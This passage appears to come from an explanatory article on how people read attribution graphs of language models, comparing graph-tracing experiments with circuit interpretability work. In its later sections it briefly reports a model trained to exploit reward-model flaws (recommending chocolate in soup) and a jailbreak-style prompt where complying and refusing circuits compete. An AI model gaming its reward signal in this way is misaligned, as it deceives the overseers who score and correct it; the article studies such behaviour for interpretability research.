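The location of the brain activity suggests that people searched differently on hard graphs. On easy graphs, activity was mostly at the back of the head, in regions involved in vision and spatial processing. On hard graphs, it also increased at the front left, among other places. Yoghourdjian and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a more systematic search, in which people compared each new path with the best one they remembered. They advise caution, because the recordings were noisy and electrodes on the scalp can't locate activity precisely.

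Relational complexity theory doesn't fully explain these failures. Moving along an edge or comparing two path lengths involves only a few variables, yet people failed when the search was large enough. *Constructivist developmental theory is needed in developmental neuroscience* makes the related objection that mental load also comes from unrelated things a person has to remember for later. Halford and colleagues acknowledge that memory, expertise and problem-solving skill also affect difficulty. So relational complexity can help identify a node that will be hard to understand, but it can't predict how hard a whole search will be.

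### Why there is no fixed limit on nodes

Estimates of working memory capacity depend on what people have to remember, so this research doesn't support a general rule such as "show at most four nodes". *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the limit for young adults at three to five meaningful items. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people remembered about eight digits, six concrete words, four or five colours, or only one or two shaded cubes. In *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) compared a model with a limit of four units with one that allows seven, and considered whether the difference arises partly because people also need attention for the operations they are carrying out.

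Remembering a path requires remembering how its nodes connect, as well as the nodes themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people memorise lists of words and then tested them on one word at a time. They made more errors with longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and very rarely by choosing a word that had not been on it. Someone reading a diagram might similarly remember "Texas", "capital" and "Austin" but forget which led to which, and asking them to list the nodes would not reveal the mistake.

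Practice can also reduce the load. When people repeatedly work out how interlocking gears turn, they learn that every other gear turns the same way and no longer need to imagine each one moving. Munoz Rubke (2025), in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, gives a similar rule that two pulleys joined by a belt turn in the same direction if the belt doesn't cross itself.

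Rules like these work for some diagrams. In a chain where each node either matches or reverses the one before it, a reader can count the reversals. The last node matches the first if the count is even and is its opposite if the count is odd. The chain from P to U has one reversal, so P and U are opposites. Node N also follows a simple rule and is 6 whenever an odd number of inputs is on. Someone who knows this rule can check the inputs one at a time, but a new reader has to discover it first. Experts and beginners may therefore find different parts of the same diagram difficult.

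Readers can look back at an earlier node in a visible diagram instead of holding it in mind, so limits measured by hiding a list and testing recall probably exaggerate the difficulty. But a visible diagram doesn't remove every limit. Du and Sun left the text and graphs on the screen until students answered, and accuracy still fell as the number of interacting variables increased. The graphs in the experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues were also visible throughout.

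An unmarked diagram shows which nodes are connected, but not what the reader has worked out so far. Readers can record this on the diagram, for example by writing "on" or "off" beside each node in the chain. In a 1997 experiment that Hegarty reviews, some people could write on the pulley diagrams, for instance drawing arrows to show which way parts moved. Among people with low spatial ability, those who made notes made fewer errors than those who did not. However, only about half of the people who could make notes chose to, and those who did may also have been more careful. Randomly assigning people to diagrams with or without the intermediate results already marked would better test how much the marks help.

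## What readers of model circuits are asked to trace

Readers in a shortest-path experiment only have to find the right edges, because the edges are facts about the graph. Each edge in an attribution graph is instead an estimate of how much one part of a language model affected another on one prompt, so readers have to know how researchers built the graph to know what a traced path means.

### How researchers build the graph

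A language model keeps a long list of numbers for each token in the prompt and updates it layer by layer. In a typical layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token separately. The units inside an MLP are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the MLPs, a cross-layer transcoder made of features. Each feature reads the numbers at one layer and stays at zero unless its input passes a threshold. When active, it adds to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The researchers trained the transcoder to reproduce the MLPs' outputs while keeping few features active. For the 18-layer research model they mostly studied, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active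 on an average token.

When the substitute replaced the MLPs, the 18-layer model's top choice for the next token stayed the same on only half of a varied set of prompts. This was a fairly hard test because the researchers had left out tokens that the model predicted with more than 80 percent confidence.

To study one prompt, researchers correct the substitute model so that it gives exactly the same output as the original. They add the difference between each real MLP output and its reconstruction back as a constant. They also freeze attention, so that each token draws on earlier tokens as it did in the original run, and freeze the factors that the model uses to rescale its numbers. The corrected substitute may still compute the output differently from the original model.

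With these parts frozen, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

edge from feature S to feature T = activation of S × weight from S to T

The weight is how much T's input changes for each unit of S's activation. Adding up the contributions from all the edges into T gives its total input. If a "say Austin" feature receives +3 from a "Texas" feature, +2 from a "say a capital" feature and −0.5 from a third feature, its total input is 4.5. A reader can add these contributions one at a time, so this is the easy kind of three-input node described in the previous section.

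The sizes of the edges don't show whether two inputs are alternatives or are both necessary, because that also depends on the threshold. If the "say Austin" feature needs an input of at least 4, it would be inactive without "Texas" (1.5) and also without "say a capital" (2.5), so both are necessary. With a threshold of 1, either would be enough, but the three edges would look the same.

An edge can also represent several routes through the model. Its weight is the sum over all paths from S to T that don't pass through another feature, including paths through different attention heads, which operate in parallel within an attention layer. A single edge from an early token to the end of the prompt may therefore combine the effects of many heads, none of which appear in the graph.

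The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader who traces backwards from the output and reaches an error node can go no further.

### How large the graphs are

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They first score each node by its influence on the output along all paths (the next section explains how) and keep the highest-scoring nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the total. They then keep the edges that account for about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the edges. They call their thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs manageable.

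The table shows how different thresholds changed the graph for one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for, with pruned nodes counted as errors.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
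| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Raising the threshold from 80 to 95 percent gives the reader more than four times as many nodes but also recovers more than half of what was missing. A designer can't settle this trade-off from reading experiments alone, because a graph small enough to read easily may leave out the part that matters.

Most pruned graphs are larger than the default one in the table. Ameisen and colleagues write that these graphs often contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. In the 2020 experiment by Yoghourdjian and colleagues, people failed most trials on some graphs with only 300 edges, so readers cannot realistically trace paths through a typical pruned attribution graph if every edge is drawn.

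Graphs of other kinds of model can be just as dense. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) built graphs for FLUX.1 schnell, which generates images from text. Each graph explains the input to one feature at one of the four steps in which the model turns noise into a picture. For features in the part of the model that handles the image, the graphs had about 10,000 nodes at first, because the same feature counted as a separate node at every position in the image.

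They reduced this number by merging the copies of each feature, which left about 900 to 1,000 nodes and 270,000 to 410,000 edges. They then pruned with the same 80 and 98 percent thresholds, applied separately to image and text, which cut the nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the edges by a factor of about 10. Dividing the typical sizes by these factors gives roughly 400 nodes and 27,000 to 41,000 edges. That is at least 70 edges per node, compared with six in the densest graphs of the 2020 experiment.

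Merging makes a graph smaller but can hide opposing effects. If a feature adds 3 to the target at one position and subtracts 3 at another, the merged edge is zero and the feature seems to do nothing. Mazur and colleagues keep a map of where each feature was active, but the map doesn't show the cancelled effects.

A larger graph isn't always much more informative. Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 30 targets with a small and a large computing budget. The larger budget roughly doubled the average size after pruning, from 317 to 652 nodes, but the correlation between the graph's estimates and the measured effects of switching features off rose only from 0.66 to 0.69. In their case studies, the researchers looked at only 50 to 100 nodes in each graph, which would be an eighth to a quarter of a graph with 400 nodes.

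Circuits for long prompts are even harder to trace. According to Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, graphs built with transcoders are typically limited to short prompts and take considerable expertise to analyse. Prompts in one benchmark they used averaged 12,374 tokens. Tan, Zhang and colleagues instead give each token one node per layer and propose splitting only the important parts of the graph into finer detail.

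### The usual layout

The interactive view of an attribution graph usually puts the prompt's tokens along the horizontal axis and the model's layers up the vertical axis, as assumed in the section on branches. Each node is one feature at one token, so the same feature can appear in several columns. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, on PyPI, describes an open-source tool with the same interface as the original papers, so this view is now available outside Anthropic.

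The layout makes some questions easy to answer. A reader can find the features active on "Texas" in the column above that word, and can tell from a feature's height whether it acts early or late in the model. With a cross-layer transcoder, however, the height shows only where a feature reads its input, because its effects can enter the model at any later layer.

The same columns could make edges harder to trace. An edge between two features at the same token runs straight up the column and passes every feature in between, so the false edges described earlier should be common there unless the designer shifts nodes sideways or hides edges until the reader selects a node. This is an inference from the geometry, and measuring readers' error rates could show how much it matters.

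Researchers also publish simplified diagrams, such as the one for the Dallas prompt. In those by Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt is at the bottom and the answer at the top, but a node's horizontal position doesn't necessarily match a token's place in the prompt. A reader who moves from the full graph to the simplified diagram can no longer assume that nodes further left belong to earlier tokens.

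### How many hops lie between the prompt and the output

The main paths in these graphs can be short. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 hops from the prompt to the output with a cross-layer transcoder, and 3.7 with transcoders trained separately for each layer. They list these numbers beside two graphs of one prompt, an analogy about capital cities. The average weights paths by their influence, so a few strong short paths can outweigh many weak long ones.

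Both averages are close to the two to five hops that most shortest-path experiments used, so the experiments match attribution graphs better in this respect than their small numbers of nodes and edges suggest. Individual paths can still be longer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph built with separate transcoders contained a seven-hop path made up entirely of features for Copenhagen, each strengthening the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with features in the first layer.

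The shorter graph is easier to read, and one missing feature can't break the chain. But it can hide something the model does. In the longer version, the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two sets of features then kept reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph doesn't show. The number of hops therefore depends partly on the substitute the researchers trained, so readers can't treat it as the number of steps in the model's reasoning.

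Another way to measure depth is to find the longest path. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, did this for Llama 3 8B Instruct as it answered questions using retrieved documents. They merged features by token and compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers on each of three benchmarks. The longest path tended to be longer when the answer was correct. They suggest that wrong answers come from shallower processing, in which the model matches surface patterns. But the longest path in a graph may carry little influence, so this result doesn't show that the main path was longer.

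### A taxonomy of graph tasks

Shortest-path experiments tested one task among many. The 2006 taxonomy by Lee and colleagues gives a way to compare that task with what circuit readers do. It sorts common tasks into four groups:

- Topology tasks ask how nodes connect. Examples are finding a node's neighbours, everything reachable from it, the neighbours that two nodes share, or the shortest path between them.
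- Attribute tasks ask about the properties of nodes or edges, such as which of a node's edges has the largest value.
- Browsing tasks are following a given path and returning to a node visited earlier.
- Overview tasks call for a quick estimate or impression, such as how large the graph is or whether it has outliers.

Lee and colleagues break these tasks into 13 simpler operations. Ten come from an earlier list for tables of data: retrieve a value, filter, compute a value, find an extreme, sort, find a range, describe a distribution, find anomalies, cluster, and correlate. The three they added are finding adjacent nodes, scanning a list of items, and combining sets of nodes (for example, to find what two sets have in common).

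One example uses a food web, a graph of which species eat which, where each edge gives a percentage of the eater's diet. To identify the American crow's main food, the reader finds the crow, finds its neighbours, picks the edge with the highest value and reads the name at the other end. Someone who wants to know which feature contributed most to "Austin" in a model circuit follows the same four steps.

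Such a breakdown shows what a task requires but not necessarily how people do it. Lee and colleagues describe the shortest-path task as a breadth-first search, in which the reader checks every node one hop away, then every node two hops away, and so on until the target appears. In the pen-tracing experiment by Dawson and colleagues, people instead followed one promising path at a time and returned to an end node when that path failed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they give only one breakdown of each task and that there may be others.

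A more recent taxonomy, *Visualization Tasks for Unlabelled Graphs* (2025), draws on theirs and others and adds tasks from 26 more papers. It covers graphs without labels, so it fits the path-tracing experiments better than it fits attribution graphs, where readers depend on labels to tell features apart.

### How circuit reading compares with the shortest-path task

The table uses the 2006 taxonomy to classify five things that circuit readers do. This classification is an interpretation, since the taxonomy is almost two decades older than these graphs.

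| Circuit task | Closest task and operations | What shortest-path experiments tested |
|---|---|---|
| Find the features active on a token | Attribute task on nodes: filter by token, then scan the labels | Not tested |
| Follow a chain to the output | Browsing task: find a node, then repeatedly find and scan its neighbours | Following edges and choosing branches, but not judging labels |
| Compare parallel routes | No single task: follow each route, compute its strength and find the largest | Comparing routes by number of hops, not strength |
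| Find inhibiting edges | Attribute task on edges: find a node's neighbours, then filter the edges by sign | Not tested |
| Judge what is missing | A question about missing information, outside the four groups | Not tested |

The second row is the best match because following a chain from "Dallas" uses the line-following skills that the shortest-path experiments measured. But the circuit reader also reads a label at each node and decides whether the step makes sense, which takes extra time and could interfere with remembering the route.

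The taxonomy's four groups also leave out some work that circuit readers do all the time, such as naming a group of nodes and deciding whether two nodes represent the same thing. Lee and colleagues list these separately as high-level tasks. In another acronym example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. A reader has to decide that these differences don't matter here, because the model only needs the first letter.

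Computers can do some overview tasks without anybody tracing a path. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) made an attribution graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's written reasoning. They pruned the graphs to the nodes and edges that accounted for a set share of the influence, such as 80 percent. They then trained a classifier to detect wrong steps from properties such as the number of active features, the graph's density and how central its nodes were.

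On arithmetic problems, the classifier scored 92 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 76 for the best method that didn't use graphs. On more realistic maths problems, it scored 70 against 63. The signs of an error also differed between kinds of problem, so a reader can't learn one general pattern for recognising faulty reasoning in a graph.

### Why fewest hops is the wrong rule

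The shortest path in an attribution graph can skip the steps that matter, as the Michael Jordan example showed. In the "DAG" graph, every group of word features also has a direct edge to the output, so the shortest path from each group is one hop. A reader who traced only those edges would learn which words matter but not how the model combined their letters.

The strength of a path's edges matters more than its length. To compare paths, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and multiply the values along each path. If a direct edge between two nodes has a value of 0.1 and a two-hop path between them has edges of 0.5 and 0.6, the two-hop path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. That is three times the strength of the direct edge, although the two-hop path would be the wrong answer in a shortest-path test.

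The usual rule for graphs with weighted edges doesn't help either. Lee and colleagues define the shortest path in such a graph as the one whose weights have the smallest sum. This works when the weights are distances or costs, but when they are strengths of effects, the rule favours the weakest edges.

The task also depends on direction. Readers can trace an attribution graph forwards from a token to find its effects or backwards from the output to find its causes, much as people in the pen-tracing experiment switched between end nodes. The two searches may lead to different paths, because the strongest edge into a node may not be the strongest edge out of the node it comes from.

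Purchase asked how many nodes one would have to remove to disconnect two others, which is closer to circuit reading than the shortest-path task. Researchers do something similar when they suppress a group of features to see whether the model still gives its answer. For the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the output but a smaller effect on the other group, which supports the graph's picture of two parallel routes. But suppressing features usually weakens an answer by some amount, whereas removing a node in Purchase's task either disconnected the pair or didn't.

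### Edges that inhibit

A negative edge means that one feature reduces the input to another. The path-tracing experiments had nothing like this. If A inhibits B and B inhibits C, raising A lowers B and so raises C. Readers therefore have to count the negative edges along a path to work out whether it raises or lowers the feature at its end, much as they could count the reversals in the on-off chain of the previous section. Because the strength calculation ignores signs, readers can tell from a high score that a path matters, but not whether it promotes the output.

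Mazur and colleagues found an example in FLUX.1 schnell. In the graph for a feature representing cats, a feature that was most active on the word "dog" had many negative edges. They suspected that this dog feature kept cats out of pictures of dogs, and tested the idea on 12 scenes with three images each.

| Change to the model on a "dog" prompt | Images with a cat |
|---|---|
| Suppress the dog features | 1 of 36 |
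| Reverse the cat-inhibiting feature | 0 of 36 |
| Do both, each less strongly | 13 of 36 |

A reader who followed only positive edges would have missed the inhibiting feature and might have expected suppressing the dog features to be enough. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the combined change used different strengths from the separate changes. Mazur and colleagues therefore treat it as evidence that the inhibiting feature contributes, but don't claim to have isolated its effect.

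Complete inhibition is harder to find because attribution graphs normally include only active features. A feature that others have pushed down to zero isn't drawn, and neither are the edges that inhibited it. Ameisen and colleagues describe "can't answer" features that are active by default but are suppressed by features for familiar names. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a reader would need to see that the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", where the features stayed on.

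### Judging what is missing

Error nodes are the only kind of gap readers can see, and they sometimes take up most of the graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when Ameisen and colleagues gave it a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes above the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. In the pruned graphs by Mazur and colleagues, features accounted for 84 percent of the target's input when the target handled text, but only 46 percent when it handled the image.

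The graph doesn't mark what it leaves out about attention. Because the researchers freeze attention patterns, the edges show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For example, the model completes one of their prompts, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show how the model picked out that word. The model probably did so because the word came after an earlier "Aunt", but a reader could trace every edge correctly without learning this.

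The problem is worse when the model's whole task is choosing where to attend. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention in terms of features and add the explanation to the graph. This supplies some of the missing information but gives readers another kind of relation to follow.

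The edges that do appear can also misrepresent the model. Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one by one and compared the effects on other features with the graph's estimates. The estimates were useful but imperfect, with a correlation of 0.72. When they disturbed both the model and its substitute, the two responded similarly one layer later, but their responses differed more in later layers. The end of a long path may therefore be less trustworthy than its beginning, even if the reader traces it correctly.

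In a shortest-path experiment, the experimenter knows the right answer and can count errors. Ameisen and colleagues had no known right answer for most of their graphs. They measured how well the graphs matched the model and used average path length as a rough guide to how easy the graphs are to understand, but left readers to judge whether the groups of features made sense. An experimenter could count errors in reading these graphs by building a small network whose main route is known in advance and asking people to find it in the graph. Adding labels, edge strengths and negative edges one at a time would show which of them makes the task harder than following lines alone.

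## Telling one path when the effect runs through many

A reader who traces "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" has found one path in the attribution graph. Other paths lead from "Dallas" to "Austin", and the words "capital" and "state" contribute through their own paths. To judge how much of the answer the traced path explains, the reader has to compare its strength with the combined strength of all the paths.

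### Adding up every path

The previous section compared two paths between the same pair of nodes, a direct edge of strength 0.1 and a two-hop path of strength 0.3. The first node's total influence on the second is their sum, 0.4. In a larger graph there are too many paths to list. If three layers of ten nodes each lie between a token and the output, and every node connects to every node in the next layer, the token has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 four-hop paths to the output.

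A matrix can add them up without listing them. Let A be a grid of numbers in which row v, column u holds the strength of the edge from u to v. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, a method for correcting facts that a model has learned, explain what happens when A is multiplied by itself:

(A²) in row v, column u = Σ (strength of u → w) × (strength of w → v)

The sum runs over every possible middle node w, so A² holds the combined strength of all two-hop paths. In the same way, A³ covers three-hop paths. Total influence is therefore:

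B = A + A² + A³ + …

An attribution graph has no cycles, because every edge leads to a later layer. It therefore has a longest path, of n hops, and every power of A beyond Aⁿ is zero. Writing I for the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere:

(I − A)(I + A + A² + … + Aⁿ) = I − Aⁿ⁺¹ = I

The second bracket must then equal (I − A)⁻¹, and subtracting I gives B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. Liu and colleagues give this formula provided that a matrix norm of A is below 1. This condition keeps the sum finite in a graph with cycles, where paths can loop forever. If the graph has no cycles, the sum has only finitely many nonzero terms.

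Adding up a feature's influence over all paths predicts its effect on the output better than its direct edge alone. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output changed. This total influence predicted the change best, followed by the feature's direct edge to the output and then its activation.

### What normalising does to the sum

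The scaling described in the previous section drops the signs of the edges and makes each node's inputs add up to 1, which turns the strength of a path into a share. This share is the chance of following the path on a random walk backwards from the output, where an edge that carries 30 percent of a node's input has a 30 percent chance of being picked. It equals the product of the path's edges. Every walk ends at a token or an error node, because only those have no inputs, so the shares of all complete paths add up to 100 percent.

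A single path's share of the influence shrinks quickly as the path gets longer. If the strongest edge carries half the incoming influence at each of four hops, the path made of those edges carries 0.5⁴ = 6.25 percent of the total, and other paths carry the rest.

| Share of the strongest edge at each hop | Two hops | Four hops | Seven hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.8% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% | 8% |
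| 90% | 81% | 66% | 48% |

For one four-hop path to carry half the total, the strongest edge would need about 84 percent of the input at every hop.

Following the strongest edge at each step doesn't always lead to the strongest path. Suppose the output gets 50 percent of its input from P and 40 percent from Q. P has ten equal inputs, while Q gets 90 percent of its input from one node. A reader who starts with P follows a path that carries 5 percent (0.5 × 0.1), while the best path through Q carries 36 percent (0.4 × 0.9).

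Error nodes limit how much of the output can be explained by paths from the prompt. In one example graph, 61 percent of the influence on the output started at the prompt's tokens when Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37 percent when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. Tracing every path from the prompt would still have left out the rest.

Normalising also discards information. Suppose a token affects the output through two features and nothing else contributes. One route raises the output by 0.6 and the other lowers it by 0.5. The result depends on how one handles the signs:

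| Method | First route | Second route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Drop the signs | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Drop the signs and scale to 100% | 55% | 45% | 100% |
| Ignore negative edges and scale to 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The net effect of 0.1 makes the token look unimportant, but blocking the second route would raise the effect to 0.6, and blocking the first would lower it to −0.5. The shares in the third row show that both routes are strong but not that they oppose each other. Neither route alone describes the effect, so a narrator has to give both with their signs. Ameisen and colleagues describe dropping the signs or ignoring negative edges, while the scores that Liu and colleagues define can be positive or negative, so opposing routes can cancel.

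Scaling also hides how large the inputs were. A node's inputs add up to 1 after scaling, whether they totaled 20 or 0.2 before. A path's share therefore describes its influence as the graph measures it, and doesn't translate into a share of the answer's probability.

### Seven routes to "Austin"

The Dallas diagram is small enough to list the routes. Lindsey and colleagues grouped its features by hand. The "capital" group, for example, contains four features that respond most strongly to the exact word, along with others that respond to words for a capital city in several languages. They describe these connections:

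- "Dallas", with some help from "state", activates "Texas".
- "Capital" activates "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote the output "Austin" directly, and also indirectly through "say Austin".
- "Dallas" also has a shortcut edge to "say Austin".

Together, these make seven routes from the prompt to the output. The weights below are invented to show how to compare the routes. "Texas" gets 70 percent of its input from "Dallas" and 30 percent from "state", and "say a capital" gets all of its input from "capital". "Say Austin" gets 50 percent from "Texas", 30 percent from "say a capital" and 20 percent from "Dallas". The output gets 60 percent from "say Austin" and 20 percent each from "Texas" and "say a capital".

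| Route to the output | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas → say Austin | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 21% |
| Capital → say a capital | 1 × 0.2 | 20% |
| Capital → say a capital → say Austin | 1 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 18% |
| Dallas → Texas | 0.7 × 0.2 | 14% |
| Dallas → say Austin (the shortcut) | 0.2 × 0.6 | 12% |
| State → Texas → say Austin | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 | 9% |
| State → Texas | 0.3 × 0.2 | 6% |

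The four two-hop routes, summed in A², carry 52 percent of the influence, and the three-hop routes, summed in A³, carry the other 48 percent. With these weights, the familiar explanation that "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and then to "Austin" covers two of the routes and 35 percent of the influence. This is the main path from "Dallas", but the two routes from "capital" together carry slightly more.

### The interventions on the Dallas prompt

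Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram by inhibiting one group of features at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They set the features in the group to a negative multiple of their normal activation, which is a stronger intervention than setting them to zero.

Inhibiting "Dallas" made the "Texas" and "say Austin" features less active but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "Texas". Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something other than a capital. These results fit two separate paths, one through "Texas" and one through "say a capital", that meet near the output.

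Lindsey and colleagues then replaced Texas with California by inhibiting the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activating California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. They report that the model gave "Austin" a probability of 98 percent before the swap and "Sacramento" 97 percent after it. Swapping in Georgia, British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced Atlanta, Victoria, Beijing and Constantinople. Some of the places that were not US states needed stronger activation, and the researchers suggest that their features fit the circuit less naturally.

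The swap is the best evidence for the route through Texas, because a model that had only memorised "Austin" as the answer to a question about Dallas should not have switched to Sacramento. "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the shortcut could still promote "Austin", but it was too weak to keep that answer. The swap doesn't show how much each route contributes in a normal run, because the researchers inhibited one set of features and artificially activated another.

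Inhibiting "Dallas" alone can't separate the two routes either, because both start there. But one could inhibit "Dallas" while holding the "Texas" features at their normal activation. Any drop in the probability of "Austin" would then come from the shortcut or another route that avoids "Texas".

Some of the results were also almost certain in advance. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their interventions keep attention fixed, as the graph does, which nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next. Suppose a graph contains the path A → B → C → output. If researchers inhibit A, they learn little from the drop in B and need to check whether C and the output change as predicted. For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's output the most important evidence. In the Dallas case, the new capitals in the output are therefore stronger evidence than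 the drop in "Texas" when they inhibited "Dallas".

### How much these graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, although they say the figure is hard to determine precisely. The published cases come from that quarter. They write that even in these cases they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that their diagrams are simplifications that depend on their own judgement.

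The researchers call their cases existence proofs. The Dallas prompt shows that the model can combine two facts in this way, but not that it does so for every question of the same form. In another case, the model had features for a rhyming word before it began writing the line ending in that word. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their transcoder missed the features.

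Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel routes in their graphs for almost every prompt, some cooperating and others competing. On a prompt designed to trick the model into giving dangerous instructions, one circuit promoted complying and another promoted refusing. As with the routes of +0.6 and −0.5, a description of the model's behaviour has to include both.

### Routes that add up to one answer

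Researchers found this in factual recall before attribution graphs took their current form. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) concluded in *Summing Up the Facts* that models often recall a fact by adding several contributions, none of which has to be enough alone. For a prompt about which country the Colosseum is in, some parts of the model promote facts about the Colosseum, others promote names of countries, and "Italy" gets support from both.

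The two routes in the 2025 Michael Jordan graph add up in a similar way. Ameisen and colleagues report that the general sports route promotes both basketball and football, while the route from the name promotes basketball and inhibits football. If the sports route added 2 to the logits of both sports, and the name route added 1.5 to basketball and subtracted 1 from football, basketball would gain 3.5 and football only 1. Describing only the name route would then leave out more than half of the support for "basketball", and describing only the sports route wouldn't explain why the model didn't answer "football".

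In arithmetic, separate routes can produce different parts of the answer. For "36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found three main routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One computes the last digit, and the other two estimate the sum with low and moderate precision. The model combines them to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the last-digit features became less active but the estimate of the sum changed little, and the model answered 98.

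The route for the last digit therefore explains well why the answer ends in 5, but poorly why it is 95. The researchers warn against reading much into patterns such as the match between 98 and 9 + 9, which also ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it gave 91.

### Weak routes that matter

A path that carries a small share of the effect can still determine the answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of the model that had been trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training. One flaw was a preference for chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

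In the graph, the route from the features for reward-model flaws to "chocolate" was quite weak. Features for ordinary recipe contexts, such as herbs, promoted the word more strongly. But when the researchers steered the flaw features negatively, the answer changed to "vegetables".

Removing a weak route can change the answer when two answers have close logits. Suppose "chocolate" has a logit of 10, "vegetables" has 9.8, and the weak route contributes 0.3 of the 10. Removing the route would lower "chocolate" to 9.7, below "vegetables", although the route contributed only 3 percent of the logit. Negative steering also subtracts more than the route normally contributes, so the experiment shows that steering the features can change the answer, but not that simply removing them would.

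Components can also seem unimportant because they work together. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) analysed how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Dylan and Ryan went to the store, Dylan gave a popsicle to", where the answer is "Ryan". Some attention heads copy a name to the output, and others, called S-inhibition heads, stop them from copying the giver's name.

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, found that a fast method for scoring edges lost some of the S-inhibition heads when they kept only about 6 percent of the edges. The method estimates how much each edge matters by itself, and these heads scored low. The researchers got the heads back by using the fast scores only to remove the least promising edges, then searching the rest for a set that together reproduced the model's behaviour.

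Gu and colleagues' combined method took 1,579 seconds, compared with 4 for the fast method and 2,921 for the slower search on the full graph. They tested only this task on one small model, and their edge scores are not the same as influence in an attribution graph. But the same problem could affect any ranking that scores parts separately, so a narrator shouldn't assume that everything below a cutoff is unnecessary.

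### Backups

Suppressing part of a path to test its importance can be misleading if a backup component takes over. Suppose one route contributes 3 units to the answer, and a second contributes nothing unless the first fails, in which case it contributes 2.5. Suppressing the first route lowers the total only from 3 to 2.5, so that route seems to matter much less than it does.

Wang and colleagues found such backups in 2022. When they switched off the heads that copy the name, other heads did much of the copying instead. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues reported that removing one attention layer from a language model could make a later layer contribute more.

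An ordinary attribution graph includes only features that are active on the prompt, so it can't show an inactive backup. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that inactive components could weaken an intervention's effect by correcting for it. In the three examples they plotted, however, when they switched off a feature that strongly influenced another in the graph, the second feature rarely stayed the same. This is some evidence that backups didn't cancel most effects between features. But they kept attention fixed during these tests, so the tests couldn't detect a backup that depends on a head attending to a different token.

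A small effect is therefore weak evidence against a path. To look for a backup, one can suppress the path, check which other features become more active, and suppress those too. Lindsey and colleagues found a related kind of alternative in the rhyming poem, where the model had features for both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it wrote the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

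### Can several circuits explain the same behaviour?

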